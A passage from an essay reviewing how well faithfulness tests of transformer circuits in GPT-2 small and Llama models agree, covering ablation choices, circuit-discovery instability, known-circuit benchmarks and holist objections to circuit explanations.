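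Two of the six circuits tested were synthetic, in networks that Tracr had compiled from short programs. Researchers had found the other four in trained transformers. These include Wang and colleagues' circuit for the sentences about Mary and John, and a circuit that completes phrases like "from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year, both in GPT-2 small.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
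|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic: proportion of x's | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Synthetic: reversing a string | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Mary and John | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Both of the discovered GPT-2 circuits were still more faithful than random circuits containing 90 per cent of the network's connections. But they failed on minimality, which suggests that they were too large. Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the connections from the circuit that handles years, and a fifth from the one that handles names, with little effect on faithfulness.

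The synthetic results show that correct circuits can pass, but compiled networks contain little besides the program, so they are an easy case. A pass is also weaker evidence than a failure, because the null hypothesis in all three tests is that the circuit is ideal. A flawed circuit can therefore pass when there is too little data to reveal the flaw. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often this happens.

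In a further test on both GPT-2 tasks, removing the circuit strangely did more damage than removing the entire network. This happened when the replacement values were activations from a similar prompt, but not when they were zeros. A problem with the replacement values can affect every test that uses them, so adding more such tests may not help.

### How tests can fail together

In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often different faithfulness scores make the same mistake. They compared pairs of equal-sized circuits on four tasks in pretrained language models and ten in networks with known circuits. They called a circuit better if it matched the full network's answers more often on new prompts, and checked whether the better circuit also scored better on faithfulness.

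Geng and colleagues compared pairs of circuits that search algorithms had found in the pretrained models. A score based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence ranked the worse circuit higher in 18 per cent of pairs under resample ablation, 28 per cent under mean ablation and 41 per cent under zero ablation. The researchers also calculated scores from logit differences and from probability differences, and all three scores were wrong together in 8.5 per cent of comparisons. If the other two had been wrong about as often as the first, but independently, all three would have been wrong together in about 3 per cent.

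The overlap is unsurprising, because all three scores came from the same runs of the same circuits. Changing the ablation gave a more independent check. Geng and colleagues made small and large edits to published circuits. On the task about years, zero ablation favoured the worse circuit in 53 per cent of pairs, compared with 6 per cent for mean ablation. But when they compared the published circuit for names with edited versions, mean ablation favoured the worse circuit in 34 per cent of pairs, compared with 4 per cent for zero ablation.

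They suspected that the replacement values disturbed the circuits' inputs, so they selected 100 mistaken rankings and restored some of the original signals from outside the circuits. This corrected 96 of the rankings, and the corrections held on new prompts. However, they tried up to 50 sets of signals for each ranking and needed only one to work. Their metric also measures only which circuit better reproduces the answers under resample ablation, not which better describes the mechanism.

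Repeating a test on new data guards against chance but not misinterpretation. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) describes five attention heads that seemed important for a copying task. On new prompts, ablating one of them had an average effect of 0.412, compared with 0.029 for random heads, and the ranking of all 144 heads hardly changed. But the heads also mattered for arithmetic. The difference between their effects on the two tasks was within the range for random heads, so the repeated result did not show that they were specialised for copying.

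Several tests can also share a flaw in their prompts. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found circuits in GPT-2 small for individual sentences that required a verb to agree with its subject. The sentence templates fell into two groups, and circuits from different groups shared almost no connections. Several tests that all use templates from one group could therefore agree on a circuit that the network doesn't use for the other group. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that existing search methods can merge two mechanisms into one circuit, so mixing the templates doesn't completely solve the problem.

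Several tests can share an error that comes from how the circuit is defined. Researchers often keep every outgoing connection of a selected component, not only the connections their search selected. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, this raised the circuits' accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points. Any test that keeps the extra connections will make the selected ones look more sufficient than they are.

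### How much do the settings matter?

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) applied EAP-IG, a popular search method that estimates the effect of patching each connection without performing every patch, to three tasks in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2. When they redrew the prompts at random from the same dataset, two circuits shared on average 56 per cent of their distinct connections. Paraphrasing the prompts had less effect, with an overlap of 80 per cent. This seems to conflict with the result about sentence templates, but that study compared circuits for single sentences, and Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the verb-agreement prompts.

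Changing the method's settings sometimes produced circuits with almost no overlap. In one Llama model, a circuit for the task about years shared only 9 per cent of its connections with the most typical circuit, although both matched the model's answers about 80 per cent of the time. On the task about names, the overlap fell to 7 per cent, but those circuits gave a different answer from the model about 70 per cent of the time, so their disagreement is little evidence of whether two good circuits exist. Méloux and colleagues caution that unstable circuits are consistent with non-identifiability but don't prove it, since some of the variation comes from noise.

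One proposal is to redraw the prompts at least 100 times and call a circuit stable only if the circuits found overlap by more than 80 per cent on average. This would show which results depend on a particular sample, but a stable circuit can still be the wrong explanation.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) varied seven choices at once for the task about Mary and John, using only options from published software. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the criteria. A fixed rule turned each of these circuits into a short statement about its size and which layers it mainly used. Two randomly chosen combinations gave different statements 73 per cent of the time. The most common statement described a large circuit mainly in the early layers, and the second most common described a small circuit mainly in the late layers.

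Mahale regards these two statements as contradictory. The difference between them may partly reflect where the search stopped, because Wang and colleagues' circuit has heads in both early and late layers, and a small circuit might include only the late ones. When Mahale compared only the layers of circuits of the same size, the statements differed in 27 per cent of pairs, compared with 38 per cent for random circuits of that size. The search therefore found something real about the network, but two careful researchers could still disagree about where the behaviour is located.

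### Evidence of different kinds

Agreement between methods is stronger evidence when the methods work in different ways. To check whether they agree on the correct circuit, researchers need a network whose circuit they already know. InterpBench, a collection described in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), provides such networks. Researchers write a program, compile it with Tracr, and then train a new transformer to have the same circuit but weights more like those of an ordinary network. Researchers have no established way to obtain a provably correct circuit for a real language model.

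Mueller and colleagues trained a network of this type on sentences like the one about Mary and John, and included it in their benchmark. They scored each search method by the probability that it ranks a connection in the true circuit above one outside it, so random guessing should score about 0.5. For GPT-2 small, they measured how much the behaviour of the circuits each method finds differs from the full model's, averaged over many circuit sizes. The best score on this measure is 0.

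| Method | How it works | Recovery of the known circuit | Departure from GPT-2's behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG (activations) | Estimates the effect of each patch | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| Information flow routes | Compares components' outputs and inputs, without intervening | 0.71 | 0.28 |
| Exact patching | Patches each connection separately | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Random scores | Guesses | 0.44 | 0.75 |

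The circuits found by exact patching came closest to GPT-2's behaviour, but in a different network, where the circuit was already known, the method recovered it less well than guessing would. Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for exact patching because it is slow, and they note that testing connections one at a time may not predict what happens when several are removed. The comparison used only one known circuit, so the ranking of methods could easily change. Still, the result is a warning against choosing a method because its circuits reproduce a model's behaviour.

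Information flow routes is the most interesting method because it can't make mistakes caused by an intervention. It recovered the known circuit almost as well as the best patching method, although its circuits were usually less faithful in language models. Part of that gap may come from the measure, since faithfulness tests use patching and Mueller and colleagues expected methods that patch in the same way to do better on them. These scores also don't measure whether the two kinds of method make the same mistakes. If they do, their agreement is weaker evidence.

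Disagreement between methods can also expose problems that more measurements with one method would not. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) recounts how researchers once treated the words a model attends to most as the reasons for its output. In 2019 Serrano and Smith removed those words and often found little effect, while removing words with low attention sometimes caused large failures.

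Another limit is that several kinds of evidence can show that certain heads matter without showing precisely what they compute. Catherine Olsson and colleagues supported their account of induction heads with six lines of evidence, including changes that occurred together during training and the plausibility of the mechanism. Yet the simple version of the mechanism recovered only 35 per cent of performance in Redwood Research's test.

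### What a defender has to explain

As a holist can point out, even several tests never test an explanation alone, because each also depends on assumptions. But it matters which assumptions the tests share. Suppose explanation H and assumption A together predict one result, H and assumption B together predict another, and neither result occurs. Then either H is false, or A and B are *both* false. If both tests rely on A, a defender can keep H by rejecting A alone.

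In Sutter and colleagues' study of addition, for example, ablating the supposed carry dimensions had little effect. A defender of the carry explanation could attribute this to self-repair. But the model's ordinary activations also lay outside the regions that changed the tens digit. Self-repair can't explain that, because those runs involved no ablation, so the defender needs a second, unrelated explanation.

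Each further excuse for a failed test makes the defence of a circuit explanation less plausible, unless a single flaw could have caused all the failures. When researchers list their assumptions, as Lin and Liu recommend, readers can look for such a flaw.

A better holist objection is that we only assume these errors are unrelated. Tests can share a source of error that nobody has noticed, such as the way researchers turned an informal explanation into a precise one. A commenter on *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* doubted that a true hypothesis could fail the test, because the hypothesis itself implies that the swaps are harmless. That is reasonable for the formal graph, but the informal claim that a head checks whether brackets are nested correctly does not imply that the network will still work with activations from 51 inputs at once. If the graph misstates the informal claim, every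 test based on the graph may fail for the same reason.

Researchers can investigate this objection but can't eliminate it. In networks with known circuits, they can count how often two methods are wrong together, much as Geng and colleagues did for faithfulness scores. Two methods that rarely fail together in those networks are a better choice for a language model than two that often do, provided that the methods fail for similar reasons in language models.

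Several failures are therefore strong evidence against an explanation when the tests have little in common. Success on all of them is less conclusive, because a rival nobody has considered may predict the same results, as happened with the coset account of the permutation networks.
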